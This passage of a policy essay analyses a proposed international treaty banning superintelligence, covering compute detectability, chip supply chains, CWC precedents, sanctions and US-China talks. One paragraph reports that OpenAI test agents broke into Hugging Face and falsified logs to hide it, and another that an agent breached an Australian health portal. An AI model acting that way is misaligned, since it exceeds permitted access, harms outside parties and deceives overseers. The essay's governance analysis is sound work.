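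Scher and colleagues add a practical reason for stopping a dangerous system before anyone trains it. Once it exists, governments must control every computer that can run it as well as those that could train another. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the treaty's limit. Developers have released many of them publicly, and the drafters accept that nobody can now stop people from using those.

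Supporters also point to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, when nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Nobody at OpenAI is reported to have chosen Hugging Face as a target, so there would have been no such decision for a ban on using AI for cyberattacks to forbid.

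The incident is good evidence that AI can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Weapons can also harm outsiders before anyone uses them, as anthrax did when it leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979. The incident is weaker evidence for banning development altogether. OpenAI had already trained the models, and the barrier between the test and the internet failed, so stricter rules for testing might have prevented the break-in. The agents were also far from superintelligent. Their behaviour makes it more plausible that people could lose control of a stronger system, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

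### The costs and the disputed forecasts

Scher and colleagues admit that under their treaty the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. The halt might last for decades. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would require states to give up almost nothing by comparison.

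Whether a ban justifies these burdens depends on forecasts that experts dispute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people from leading AI conferences, in which an alarming minority, 38 per cent, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The drafters argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This argument is strong if that estimate is roughly right and the ban would lower the risk. The second condition depends on states outside the ban, because if one of them continued development, the members would bear the burdens and might still face the danger.

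The same dispute determines how hard states would resist a ban. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition. Hunt also supports a halt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, but accepts that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from superintelligence. A government that shares Browne's forecast would lose little by accepting a ban, as states did when they banned blinding lasers. A government that expects to keep control of the technology would see a ban as more like giving up nuclear weapons and would probably refuse.

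Weapons law offers little precedent for states giving up so much before a threat exists. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as an example of states acting this early, but, as they acknowledge, it does not stop anyone from making such a laser. Governments banned the possession of gas only after armies had used it in several wars.

### How visible AI development is

Training the most capable AI systems is easier to detect than storing nerve gas. The largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts, about as much as a city, and need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Scher and colleagues also consider smaller sites. They think nobody could easily hide one equivalent to 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites below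 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The supply chain for advanced processors is also unusually narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Sarin's ingredients, by contrast, come from an ordinary chemical industry found in many countries.

A satellite cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing. The same hardware can train a new system, answer questions with an old one or help to design medicines. The draft treaty would therefore put inspectors and cameras in data centres, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check it. Those methods need the owner's cooperation, so other governments could see a non-party's data centre without learning what it was training there.

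Falling computing needs would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and those chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the trend continued for four years, reaching the same capability would take one eighty-first as many operations, and the 16 chips could perform them in about nine days.

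That is why the drafters would also ban some research, although research is harder to detect than a power station. They think policing it is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The trend affects old capabilities more than new ones. A state racing to build the most powerful system would still want all the chips it could get, so the leading projects could stay visible even after older systems had become easy to hide.

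A developer could also spread one training run over many small sites. The draft treats linked chips as a single cluster, which makes this illegal but no easier to detect. The developer could instead rent chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

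The visibility of AI development would help states enforce a treaty ban more than it would help them create a customary one. Everyone can see that American and Chinese companies are training larger systems, and governments do not call this illegal. Open practice by the most powerful states supports a rule that permits it, as it did with nerve gas arsenals during the Cold War. States may also break a ban even when violations are visible. In the earlier model, where a state loses 40 if caught, a state that expected to gain 100 from superintelligence would break the ban even if detection were certain.

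### Ways to reach a state that stays outside

Even if nearly every state joined a treaty banning superintelligence, the treaty would not bind the few that stayed out. The CWC has 193 parties and has been in force for nearly thirty years, but no clear customary ban on possession has emerged. Scher and colleagues expect most states to follow if the United States and China lead. They also note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after joining and then leaving. If supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, even one state developing it outside the treaty would defeat the ban's purpose.

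Trade limits put pressure on outsiders without claiming to bind them. The CWC sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules:

- Parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, only to other parties and only for a few purposes, including medical research.
- Since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. This list includes thiodiglycol, which van Anraat sold to Iraq.
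- They may export Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, to a non-party only if its government certifies that the use is peaceful and that it will not pass them on.

These rules make staying outside the CWC harder and more expensive. They may have encouraged some states to join, but Egypt and Israel have stayed out despite them for more than 26 years.

Like the CWC, the draft AI treaty would restrict trade with non-parties. Its parties would normally refuse to sell them chips or chipmaking machines. This could hurt non-parties more than the CWC's limits do, because few companies make the equipment. It would work best against a country with no chip industry. China already makes some notable AI chips, so if it stayed outside the treaty, losing access to these goods would slow it down but might not stop it. The United States also restricts chip sales to stay ahead of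 China, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a safety rule about chips has the same aim.

The Security Council could directly bind a state that has not joined a treaty, as it bound North Korea in resolution 1718. It could also order every state to pass laws against private developers, modeled on resolution 1540. Such an order would suit AI fairly well because companies build most of the leading systems. But the United States and China could each veto an order against themselves or a friendly government.

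Countries can apply criminal law to companies without waiting for a treaty. ControlAI's draft would punish individuals with up to life in prison and companies with fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison. Since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, laws in those two countries would cover most of the work that worries supporters of a ban.

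Those laws would be much weaker against a foreign government. ControlAI's draft does not criminalise activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a laboratory could avoid the ban by moving abroad. The CWC, by contrast, requires each party to punish its nationals for forbidden acts they commit in other countries. Even a law that covered acts abroad would face the objection Akande raises about new war crimes, that a foreign official may be immune from prosecution for official acts his own state never agreed to treat as crimes.

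If sanctions failed, members of the draft treaty could try to disrupt a project by other means. Some, such as cutting off trade, are generally lawful. But a group of states could not make it lawful to bomb a data centre by agreeing to it among themselves. As with the missile strikes on Syria, the attackers would need a claim of self-defence or the Security Council's authorisation. To claim self-defence, they would have to argue, with a forecast as their evidence, that training an AI system amounted to an imminent armed attack.

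An existing customary rule covers some of the harm that AI development can cause. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, over mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. VOA reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If American officials had known of such an intrusion and let it continue, Australia could have argued that the United States had broken this duty. States disagree about how the duty applies to computer networks, and it would not stop anyone from training an AI system. But it binds states even if they have not signed a treaty, as does the rule on fallout from nuclear tests.

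### Where governments stand

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a ban on development. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower progress in AI in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders urged Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence (Zee News, *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to 'hit the brakes' on AI*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

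In January 2026, Lord Hunt asked the British government whether it planned to propose an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Sobel's bill is unlikely to force a decision, because it is a private member's bill and these very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

Trump and Xi have found it easier to agree on limiting the use of AI. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese state media reported Xi saying more generally that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent's account describes a political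 understanding, and he did not say that either leader considered it a legal duty.

The two governments also agreed in September to hold what the United States calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term covers AI in general and not only the systems campaigners want to ban.

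The dialogue does touch on development. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. They are also setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Even so, each government would learn things about the other's AI development from reports of what went wrong during tests that it could not learn from satellites.
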